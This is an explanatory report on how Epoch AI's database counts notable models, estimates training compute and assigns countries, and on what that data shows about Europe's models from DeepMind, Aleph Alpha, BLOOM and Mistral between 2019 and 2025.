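# Europe in Epoch AI's data on notable models and training compute, 2019–2025

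## How Epoch AI counts models, estimates compute and assigns countries

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence. Its public database of AI models lists each model's developer, country and release date and, where Epoch can estimate it, the amount of computation used to train it. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, takes its country counts of notable models from this database.

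Epoch's data can be used to measure Europe's share of notable models, the ones Epoch judges to matter most, and its share of the computation used to train large models between 2019 and 2025. "Europe" here means the EU, the United Kingdom and other European countries. Both shares depend heavily on how Epoch and its users count.

Training a model means using a large body of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

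### From a 2022 paper to 3,731 models

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering data on AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Their breakthrough paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022 and estimated the training compute of each. Compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. Around the end of 2015 a separate group of models appeared, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, for which large companies used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend would predict. The volunteers formed an organization in April 2022 and kept extending the dataset. The fast growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or a doubling in a little under six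 months.

Sevilla and colleagues also warned in the paper that they had selected models from 2020 onward subjectively, because new models have had little time to collect citations or prove their importance. This affects almost the whole period from 2019 to 2025. They called the dataset biased "in a number of important ways" and cautioned against strong conclusions.

The database has since grown to 3,731 models. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its fields, gives these subsets:

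| Subset | Test | Models |
|---|---|---|
| With a compute figure | Reported or estimated training compute | 1,429 (38%) |
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 (30%) |
| Possibly large-scale | Known or suspected to reach 10^23 FLOP | 521 (14%) |
| Frontier | Top five by training compute at release | 138 (4%) |

The subsets overlap, but a large-scale model is notable only if it meets one of the notability criteria. The table includes the word "possibly" because many developers publish too little for Epoch to be sure that a model qualifies as large-scale. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that an initial search confirmed 81 large-scale models and found another 86 that might qualify.

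The threshold for a large-scale model stays at 10^23 FLOP even as the largest models use more compute. Rahman and colleagues estimate that reaching it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a modest company can afford. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP, over a hundred times the threshold. Because GPT-4 and a model just above the threshold each count as one large-scale model, a region can have a respectable number of these models but very little of the compute.

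### What makes a model notable

A model has to pass only one of six tests. The current list, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, is:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- use by more than a million people a month;
- the best results of any model at the time, usually on an established benchmark (a standard test that lets researchers compare models);
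- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- a decision by Epoch's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others.

Several of these criteria leave room for judgement, and the last is entirely a matter of judgement. When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch prefers to list only the most compute-intensive version, so a family of five models can count as one.

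The rules have changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, gives a citation threshold of 1,000 and includes no cost test. It is unclear when the threshold rose to 5,000, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for the change and Epoch AI's main data page still gives 1,000. The difference probably matters little for models from 2025, which have hardly had time to reach either number. It could matter more for academic work from 2019 or 2020, if Epoch AI applied the higher threshold to old entries.

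The cost test is the more important one for Europe because its threshold moves. The threshold is 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, with a floor of $1 million, so the floor has no effect once a model costs more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. With Grok 4 as the most expensive model so far, the threshold is $4.9 million, and a $3 million training run fails the test. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, cost about $1.1 million by Epoch's estimate, which is above the floor but well below $4.9 million.

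Spending on the largest models has grown 2.4-fold a year, by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, a cost threshold of $4.9 million becomes nearly $12 million a year later. A laboratory that spent $8 million on its best model in the first year and $11 million in the second would pass and then fail, despite raising its budget by more than a third. Similarly, if a region's largest budgets grow more slowly than the world's largest, its models drop below the threshold one after another. The cost rule therefore tends to lower such a region's count, but it can't by itself explain a fall, because a cheap model can still qualify by topping a benchmark or attracting a million users.

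Epoch AI also defines frontier models differently on different pages. The guide to the fields uses the top five models by training compute at release, as did an earlier page on large-scale models. The main data page uses the top ten. A European model that ranked seventh at release would be a frontier model only under the top-ten definition.

Epoch's data also leaves out models that its staff haven't found. Rahman and colleagues searched news and websites in 15 languages besides English, looking at the top 100 results for a handful of AI terms in each. The languages included French, German, Spanish and Portuguese but not Italian, Polish or Dutch. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), warns that Epoch may overlook models from countries that receive less coverage. Epoch also keeps adding older models, and each AI Index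 uses a copy of the data from a particular day. The worldwide count of notable models for 2024 was 61 in the 2025 edition and 98 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Differences in Europe's numbers between editions therefore partly reflect Epoch's addition of models it had missed.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch relies mainly on two methods, which it sets out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

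The method it prefers is to count the operations. A language model processes text as tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so 4 more. The total is 6 per parameter per token:

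training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer trains a model on the same data more than once, Epoch counts every pass. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, Epoch counts only the active parameters.

Llama 2-70B makes a good worked example, because Meta disclosed a lot about it. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass:

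6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. In large training runs it is usually 30% to 50%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, a figure that already combines the number of chips with the time. The chips were Nvidia A100s, with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's notes assume 40% utilization:

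1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (311.84 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The first estimate is about 9% higher than the second, which is close agreement for two calculations that share almost no inputs. Both are about eight times the large-scale threshold for Llama 2-70B. Epoch prefers counting operations because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization, as it did here.

Compute is much harder to estimate for most of the biggest models. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of how long the training ran and on what hardware. When even those are missing, Epoch can fit a curve to the test scores of models whose compute it knows, then use it to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would probably have needed. The difficulty is growing, since Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset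 sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. All three companies are American, and Europe's share of compute is calculated from a total whose largest figures are among the least certain.

Epoch labels each record by how uncertain its compute estimate is, and intends each label as a 90% confidence interval. A "Confident" estimate should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. Llama 2-70B is labelled "Confident", so if its estimate is around 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the interval runs from about 2.7 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^24, all above the large-scale threshold. A "Likely" estimate of 5 × 10^23 has an interval from 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^24, so the model may fall below the threshold, but it still counts as one full large-scale model.

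Compute figures are missing for 62% of the models, so these models add nothing to their regions' compute totals, however large they were. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further, also affects comparisons between regions, because Epoch counts the original training of any base model as part of training compute. If a European company fine-tuned Llama 2-70B, the resulting model's training compute would be more than 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it used by Meta.

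### Which country gets the model

Epoch's country field lists the country or countries of the organizations that developed a model. Epoch adds the label "Multinational" for organizations with ties to more than one country. This label can appear alongside country names. For example, Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* lists Google's Gemini under the United States, the United Kingdom and "Multinational".

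In its chart of large-scale models by country, Epoch AI assigns a model to a country only if all its developers come from there. Models whose developers come from different countries are listed as "Multinational" and count towards no country. Epoch assigns international companies to the country of their headquarters, which it acknowledges may understate the work of developers in countries with few large-scale models. Rahman and colleagues treated DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, differently, counting it as British until April 2023 and as multinational after its merger with Google Brain.

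The AI Index assigns models to countries by author instead of by company. In both the 2025 and 2026 editions, a country gets credit for a model if at least one author is at a university or company there. Stanford HAI notes that this can count the same model more than once.

Suppose a company in Paris and a company in California train a model together, and that authors from both sign the paper.

| Rule | What decides | Who gets the model |
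|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, country field | Countries of all the developers | France and the United States |
| Epoch AI, large-scale chart | The developers' shared country, if they have one | "Multinational"; neither country |
| Stanford HAI, AI Index | The institution of any one author | One model for France, one for the United States |

France therefore has one model or none, depending on the rule, and the country totals in the AI Index count the model twice. If the Paris team were a branch of the Californian company, the large-scale chart would assign the model to the United States alone. If the Californian company built everything itself but one author worked at a French university, France would still get full credit in the AI Index. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses a fourth rule for the same Epoch data, which would assign the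 joint model to the country where the authors' primary organization is located.

The AI Index counts a model built by a French and a German company once for each country, so adding up the national figures to get a European total counts it twice. Epoch's large-scale chart classifies the same model as "Multinational", so neither country's total includes it, even though both companies are European.

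## European models from 2019 to 2022: DeepMind, Luminous and BLOOM

Between 2019 and 2022, three arguably European developers trained models close in scale to the world's largest. DeepMind, in London, trained several. Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, and BigScience, an international research project that used a French public supercomputer, each trained one in 2022.

The table below compares their models with two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The compute figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, except those marked "about", which are calculations from the developers' papers.

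| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | October 2019 | 139 million | about 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 | 1.0 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 6.31 | 2.0 |
| AlphaCode | DeepMind | February 2022 | 41 billion | about 2.4 at most | 0.8 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 5.76 | 1.8 |
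| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | about 25 | 8.0 |
| Flamingo | DeepMind | April 2022 | 80 billion | 2.19 | 0.7 |
| BLOOM | BigScience and Hugging Face | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.66 | 1.2 |
| Luminous-supreme | Aleph Alpha | August 2022 | 70 billion | 3.55 | 1.1 |

### DeepMind's move from games to language

DeepMind was already doing very large training runs before 2019. Epoch estimates that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, took 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP to train, slightly more than GPT-3 took three years later. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so it's unclear which used more, but the amounts were similar. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) says OpenAI rapidly caught up with a frontier that DeepMind's Go systems had set.

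AlphaStar, DeepMind's best-known system of 2019, was probably a smaller effort. It played the strategy game StarCraft II better than 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* describes 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. With a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second and 40% utilization, that gives:

12 × 32 chips × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × (123 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP

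This total is below the large-scale threshold of 10^23 FLOP. But Google also sold these chips on boards of four, and if the paper's "32" refers to boards, the total is about four times as high and close to GPT-3's.

Gopher, a DeepMind language model from December 2021, is the clearest case of a European laboratory near the top in training compute. Its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Epoch uses DeepMind's own figure of 6.31 × 10^23, which is 25% higher and twice GPT-3's compute. The only earlier language model that clearly used more compute was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia had announced two months before. It used roughly 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. Gopher therefore comfortably met Epoch AI's top-five definition of a frontier model.

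Gopher didn't stay near the top for long. Four months later, Google released PaLM, which it had trained on 780 billion tokens. That works out at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, four times Gopher's total.

DeepMind's other models of 2022 used less compute. AlphaCode wrote programs to solve competition problems. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its 41 billion parameters and 967 billion tokens give 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but this is an upper limit, because AlphaCode had two parts and each token passed through only one of them.

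DeepMind built Flamingo, which answered questions about images and video, by adding 10 billion parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion, which it left unchanged. Epoch estimates that training Flamingo took 2.19 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 1,536 TPU v4 chips ran for 15 days at 40% utilization. This estimate excludes the compute used to train Chinchilla. Epoch normally includes the base model's compute, as it does for OPT-IML, Meta's fine-tuned version of its OPT-175B model. Including it here would raise Flamingo's total to about 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Gopher's.

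### Chinchilla and the balance between parameters and data

Chinchilla ranks below Gopher on compute, but it had far more influence on how other developers trained their models. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) had recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under its recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

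DeepMind's researchers tested this by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens. By this standard, the large models of the day were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

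Chinchilla was the demonstration. DeepMind gave it about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tests. It also needed only a quarter as many operations as Gopher to produce each token. DeepMind described the training budgets of Chinchilla and Gopher as equal, but Epoch's table lists Gopher with 10% more training compute. The figures come from different papers, which evidently used different methods to count operations.

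Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the compute formula becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. GPT-3's compute would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens.

The entries in *Compute-intensive models* show that developers began training on more tokens per parameter. Gopher had 1.1, and GPT-3 and OPT-175B each had 1.7. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, had 21, and Llama 2-70B had 29. Meta's researchers named Chinchilla as one of the two models they measured LLaMA-65B against. The timing is consistent with DeepMind's paper having influenced the shift, but developers also had a commercial reason to prefer smaller models, so the paper may not account for all of it.

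DeepMind does less well on other measures of influence. Cottier and colleagues counted how often the ten largest publicly documented language models used each company's technical innovations. Google's other laboratories came first, followed by OpenAI with about a third as many uses, then Meta and DeepMind. DeepMind did better on citations per author, with 47 against Microsoft's 26.

### Luminous

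Aleph Alpha's Luminous language models came in three main sizes: base (13 billion parameters), extended (30 billion) and supreme (about 70 billion). Customers could use them over the internet but couldn't download them.

The company's model card for Luminous-supreme, a short technical description of the model, lists about 1.07 trillion training tokens, from sources in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and roughly 839,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. This is enough information to use both of Epoch's methods for estimating training compute. Counting operations gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while the hardware method, with an assumed utilization of 30%, gives 2.8 × 10^23. Epoch's entry, 3.55 × 10^23, is the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product).

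That figure is probably too low. According to Epoch's notes, Aleph Alpha reported a speed of 167 trillion operations per second on each chip, 54% of the A100's peak. Using that speed instead of assuming 30% raises the hardware estimate to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, much closer to the operation count. The difference is well within the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for a "Confident" estimate, but it would raise Luminous-supreme's compute from slightly above GPT-3's to about one and a half times as much.

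Even so, GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, and PaLM had used five to seven times as much compute as Luminous-supreme. Aleph Alpha's choice of model size was more up to date, since Luminous-supreme's ratio of 15 training tokens per parameter was much closer to Chinchilla's than to GPT-3's.

Aleph Alpha later stopped competing to build the largest models and focused on AI software for companies and governments. Its Pharia-1-LLM-7B, from August 2024, was trained with 4.43 × 10^23 FLOP, only 25% more than Epoch's figure for Luminous-supreme, from two years earlier.

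### BLOOM

BLOOM was an attempt to build an open model of GPT-3's size outside the big technology companies. BigScience, the project behind it, brought together more than a thousand researchers from over 70 countries. Hugging Face, a company based in New York with French founders, coordinated the work. The French research bodies CNRS and GENCI provided computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download the finished model.

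Epoch estimates BLOOM's compute from the hardware, assuming 30% utilization:

384 chips × 117 days × 86,400 seconds × (314 × 10^12) × 0.30 = 3.66 × 10^23 FLOP

Counting operations instead, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results differ by less than 6%, so BLOOM's compute is better established than Luminous-supreme's.

BLOOM was trained on only 2.1 tokens per parameter. By Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would have suited a model of about 55 billion parameters, less than a third of BLOOM's size. The researchers could hardly have known this in time, because DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper on 29 March, and a 117-day run that ended before BLOOM's release on 11 July must have begun by mid-March.

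Neither BLOOM nor Luminous-supreme was a frontier model under the top-five definition. When BLOOM came out, at least seven earlier models had been trained with more compute: PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla, OPT-175B, Google's BIG-G 137B and Parti, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. All seven had also used more compute than Luminous-supreme, which came out a month after BLOOM.

BLOOM's funding and hardware were French, but its coordinating company was formally American and its researchers came from all over the world, so whether it was European depends on the criterion. Epoch lists Hugging Face and BigScience as the developers and the United States, France and "Multinational" as the countries, so BLOOM adds nothing to France's total in the large-scale chart. Epoch's table has columns for the type and number of chips but none for where they were or who paid for them. BLOOM is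 good evidence that Europe could pay for and host a large training run, though the country label obscures this. It is much weaker evidence that Europe had a developer able to do the same again by itself.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* lists BLOOM's nationality as "indeterminate". It estimates BLOOM's training cost at $2.29 million, slightly more than the $2.11 million it gives for Chinchilla. These cost estimates are very rough, since Gopher's is $8.55 million, four times Chinchilla's, for almost the same amount of compute.

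BigScience was a temporary project that wound down after releasing BLOOM. Hugging Face went on to a similar collaboration, BigCode, which built models for writing software.

### Notable models by country, and DeepMind's part in them

The 2023 edition was the first AI Index to count models by country from Epoch's data. Earlier editions came out before Epoch existed. The 2023 edition used a copy of the database from 14 November 2022, which held 38 "significant" systems released that year. "Significant" was the AI Index's term at the time for notable models.

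| Country or region | Systems in 2022 | Authors in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 285 |
| EU and United Kingdom | 12 | 155 |
| United Kingdom alone | 8 | 139 |
| Germany | 2 | 7 |
| Sweden | 1 | 8 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 49 |

Sweden's count of one system is an inference, because the AI Index's country chart leaves Sweden out but the European total reaches 12 only if Sweden has one. For 2019 to 2021, the edition plots Europe's count as a line without printing the numbers.

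Twelve out of 38 would give Europe 32% of the year's notable models, but the true share may be a little lower. The 12 is a sum of national counts, and one language model from 2022 had authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and India. If that model was among the 38, Europe's total includes it twice. BLOOM, however, seems to be missing from the count. It had many authors at French institutions, but the AI Index found only one French author that year.

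The United Kingdom had 139 of the 155 authors, or 90%, and the whole EU had 16. Luminous isn't in the AI Index's separate list of large language and multimodal models. The AI Index steering committee chose those models by hand, and the AI Index says the list may be incomplete.

The AI Index doesn't divide the eight British systems by developer. DeepMind released AlphaCode, Chinchilla and Flamingo in 2022, so if the November copy included all three, DeepMind had at least three of the eight. Epoch's training compute figures for Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo, Luminous-supreme and BLOOM add up to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The first three, all from DeepMind, account for two thirds of that total, or 80% if BLOOM is excluded.

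Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. Cottier and colleagues still treat the two separately for these years because DeepMind had "significant operational independence" until the 2023 merger. That is a reasonable basis for calling its researchers' work British. But Google designed the chips that DeepMind trained on and, as its owner, could decide how many it got. If Epoch had assigned DeepMind to its owner's country, Luminous-supreme would have been the only one of the five models counted as wholly European.

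## Mistral and the fall in Europe's notable-model count, 2023 to 2025

Stanford HAI counted 25 European notable models for 2023, three for 2024 and two for 2025. These figures come from three editions of the AI Index, each based on a different copy of Epoch's database.

| Year | AI Index edition | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | 61 | 15 | 25 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
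| 2025 | 2026, first version | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2026, revised | 59 | 35 | 2 |

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 25 notable models for the EU and the United Kingdom together, including eight from France, five from Germany and four from the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's summary of the findings compares the American count with the EU's 21, which excludes the four British models. Comparing that 21 with the later figures for all of Europe understates the fall.

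All three European models of 2024 were French, and they were probably all Mistral's, since Stanford HAI credits Mistral with three models that year. In 2025 there was one French model and one British model, but Stanford HAI doesn't name either. Mistral isn't in the chart of leading developers for 2025, but the chart omits some developers with a single model, so the French model could still be Mistral's.

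### Why the editions don't form a trend

The worldwide totals show how much Epoch's additions and removals change the count for a given year:

| Edition (date of data) | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (November 2022) | | | 38 | | | |
| 2024 | | | | 89 | | |
| 2025 (March 2025) | 51 | 54 | 86 | 105 | 61 | |
| 2026, first version (February 2026) | 37 | 50 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 |
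| 2026, revised (April 2026) | 37 | 50 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 102 |

The 2025 AI Index reported a 42% fall in the number of notable models between 2023 and 2024, which Stanford HAI suggested might be due to larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches. The 2026 edition reports a fall of only 18% for the same period, because most of the apparent decline was due to missing data.

Comparing counts from different editions can make a fall look like a rise. Quartz reported the first-version figures for 2025 as 50 American models and 30 Chinese, double the 15 Chinese models printed a year earlier for 2024. Stanford HAI says in the same edition as the 2025 figures that releases fell in every major region that year. If so, its February 2026 data must have included at least 31 Chinese models for 2024, more than twice the number printed a year earlier, and at least 51 American models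 rather than 40.

Stanford HAI later revised the 2025 figures to 59 and 35, and the web version of *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) now uses them. If the 2024 entries stayed the same, the number of Chinese models rose by at most 13%, from at least 31 to 35. The revised edition still describes a decline in every major region, even though its worldwide total rises from 98 to 102. Stanford HAI seems to have updated the numbers without updating the text.

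In a summary of the AI Index, Fudan University similarly combines counts of 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023 with counts of 40 and 15 for 2024 as evidence that the gap between the two countries had narrowed. Incomplete 2024 data account for at least 11 of the 21 models in the apparent American decline.

Europe's figures for earlier years changed too. In the 2023 edition, Europe led China by 12 systems to 3 in 2022. A year later, Stanford HAI wrote that 2023 was the first year since 2019 in which Europe had surpassed China. These two accounts of 2022 conflict, so the data or Stanford HAI's counting method must have changed.

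Revisions can also lower a count. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 and the total for 2020 fell from 54 to 50. Totals would fall if Epoch had applied its higher citation threshold to old entries, though other corrections could have the same effect.

A series from a single copy of the data avoids most of these problems. The April 2026 copy lists 119 models worldwide for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 102 for 2025, and the 2025 figure will probably rise as Epoch finds more. But Stanford HAI gives Europe's number only for the latest year and plots earlier years as an unlabelled line.

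It is still fairly clear that Europe's count fell. Using one copy of the data, Stanford HAI reported that both the EU and the United Kingdom released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023. Using another, it reported that every major region declined again in 2025. The size of Europe's fall is less certain, but revisions to the data are unlikely to explain it. Between 2023 and 2025, the worldwide total fell by 14%, while Europe's fell from 25 to two. A 14% fall would have left Europe with about 21 models.

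### Mistral's models

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had co-written the Chinchilla paper. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA.

The table below lists Mistral's main models up to mid-2025, with compute figures and confidence labels from Epoch AI. "Open weights" means anyone can download the model's parameters.

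| Model | Released | Access | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Open weights | none given | Confident |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Open weights | 7.7 | Speculative |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Online only | 110 | Likely |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Open weights | 23 | Speculative |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights, non-commercial | 210 | Likely |
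| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | Open weights | 12 | Confident |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Online only | none given | Unknown |

By these figures, Mistral used about 14 times as much compute for Mistral Large as for Mixtral 8x7B, which it had released less than three months earlier. The true ratio could be very different, because the "Speculative" estimate for Mixtral 8x7B is so uncertain that the model might fall below the large-scale threshold.

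The two largest numbers are Epoch AI's estimates for Mistral Large and Large 2. For Mistral Large, Epoch took the known cost of training and calculated how much computation it would buy at the prices of Scaleway, a French company that rents out chips. If Mistral paid less than Scaleway's price, the estimate is too low. For Large 2, Epoch combined this method with details of the training cluster and a calculation from the model's test scores.

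When Epoch tested the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave almost twice the true figure. The method overestimates compute for developers that get good results from little of it. Epoch's "Likely" label allows for much larger errors, with a range for Large 2 of 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

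If the figures are taken at face value, Large 2 used as much compute as GPT-4, which was released 16 months earlier. Five earlier models have higher figures in Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. Large 2 would therefore count as a frontier model under Epoch's top-ten definition but not its top-five one. Of the developers of the 33 models on the list, only Mistral and DeepMind are European.

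Large 2 was also close to the best models in ability. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mistral said it performed "on par with" GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, supports that. Large 2 scores 127.5, compared with 128.8 for GPT-4o, 126.9 for Claude 3 Opus and 129.0 for Llama 3 405B. The best model available at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130.0.

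Medium 3 was much further behind, scoring 135.3, nearly 12 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out three weeks earlier. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* ranks it 25th of the 115 models Epoch was tracking when Medium 3 was released. The comparison is a little unfair, since Medium 3 wasn't Mistral's largest model. But Mistral released no new flagship for more than 16 months after Large 2, apart from an update in November 2024.

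That flagship, Large 3, came out in December 2025. According to LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512 Eagle)*, it has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active on any given token, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Counting only the active parameters, and assuming 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which would be typical of a leading model, gives:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (20 to 30 × 10^12) = 4.9 to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP

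The hardware is consistent with this. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilization, 3,000 H200s perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, so the run would have taken seven to ten weeks. To match Epoch's compute figure for Large 2, Mistral would have had to train Large 3 on about 85 trillion tokens. Large 3 therefore probably took less compute than Large 2, unless Epoch's estimate for Large 2 is much too high. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, roughly 70 to 100 times as much as this calculation gives for Large 3.

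Mistral released the weights of a larger model, Large 4, in late October 2026. It has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

### Which Mistral models are notable

Large 2 is the only Mistral model that Stanford HAI names as notable in the 2025 edition. The training costs suggest what the other two from 2024 might be. Llama 2-70B cost about $1.1 million for 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, by Epoch's estimates. At that rate, Mistral's models would have cost:

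| Model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | $29 million |
| Mistral Large | $15 million |
| Mistral Large 3 | $7 million to $10 million |
| Mixtral 8x22B | $3.1 million |
| Mistral Small 3 | $1.6 million |

These are rough figures, and probably too high for the newer models, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar.

Mistral Large easily passes the cost test. Mixtral 8x22B is a plausible third, since it cost more than the $1 million floor and passes unless another developer had already spent more than $310 million on a model by April 2024. The smaller Mistral models that Epoch lists from that year, such as NeMo and Ministral, would need to qualify another way, for example by topping a benchmark.

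The cost test was harder to pass in 2025 because Grok 4 raised the threshold to $4.9 million. Mistral Large 3, the flagship model of Europe's best-known developer, cost close enough to that amount that cheaper chips could have put it below the threshold. It could still have qualified through wide use or Epoch's judgement, but hardly through citations, because a model released in December would have had no time to collect them.

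### Testing the explanations for the fall

The cost rule can't explain much of the drop in Europe's count between 2023 and 2024, because cheap models can still qualify in other ways. But it can lower Europe's share by adding more American and Chinese models to the data.

The loss of academic models is a better explanation. According to the 2024 edition, universities produced 15 of the 89 notable models of 2023 by themselves and another 21 with companies, which together make up 40% of the total.

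| Year, as first printed | Industry | Academia | Industry and academia | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 2 |
| 2024 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Industry's count rose in both years, and the whole decline in the first printed totals between 2023 and 2024 came from models with university involvement. Europe would have been very vulnerable to this decline. Eight of its 25 models in 2023 came from EU countries other than France and Germany, apparently with no more than two each, and few of those countries had companies training large models. Stanford HAI doesn't say how many of the 25 were academic, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also warns that a count of zero academic models means only that Epoch hadn't identified any as notable, and that papers can take years to gain recognition, so some European models may still be added.

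The AI Index credits a model to every author's country, which led to a lot of double counting in 2023. The seven non-European countries in its chart have 92 models between them, more than the 89 that existed worldwide, and adding France, Germany and the United Kingdom brings the total to 109. Many of Europe's 25 could therefore have been joint work with authors elsewhere.

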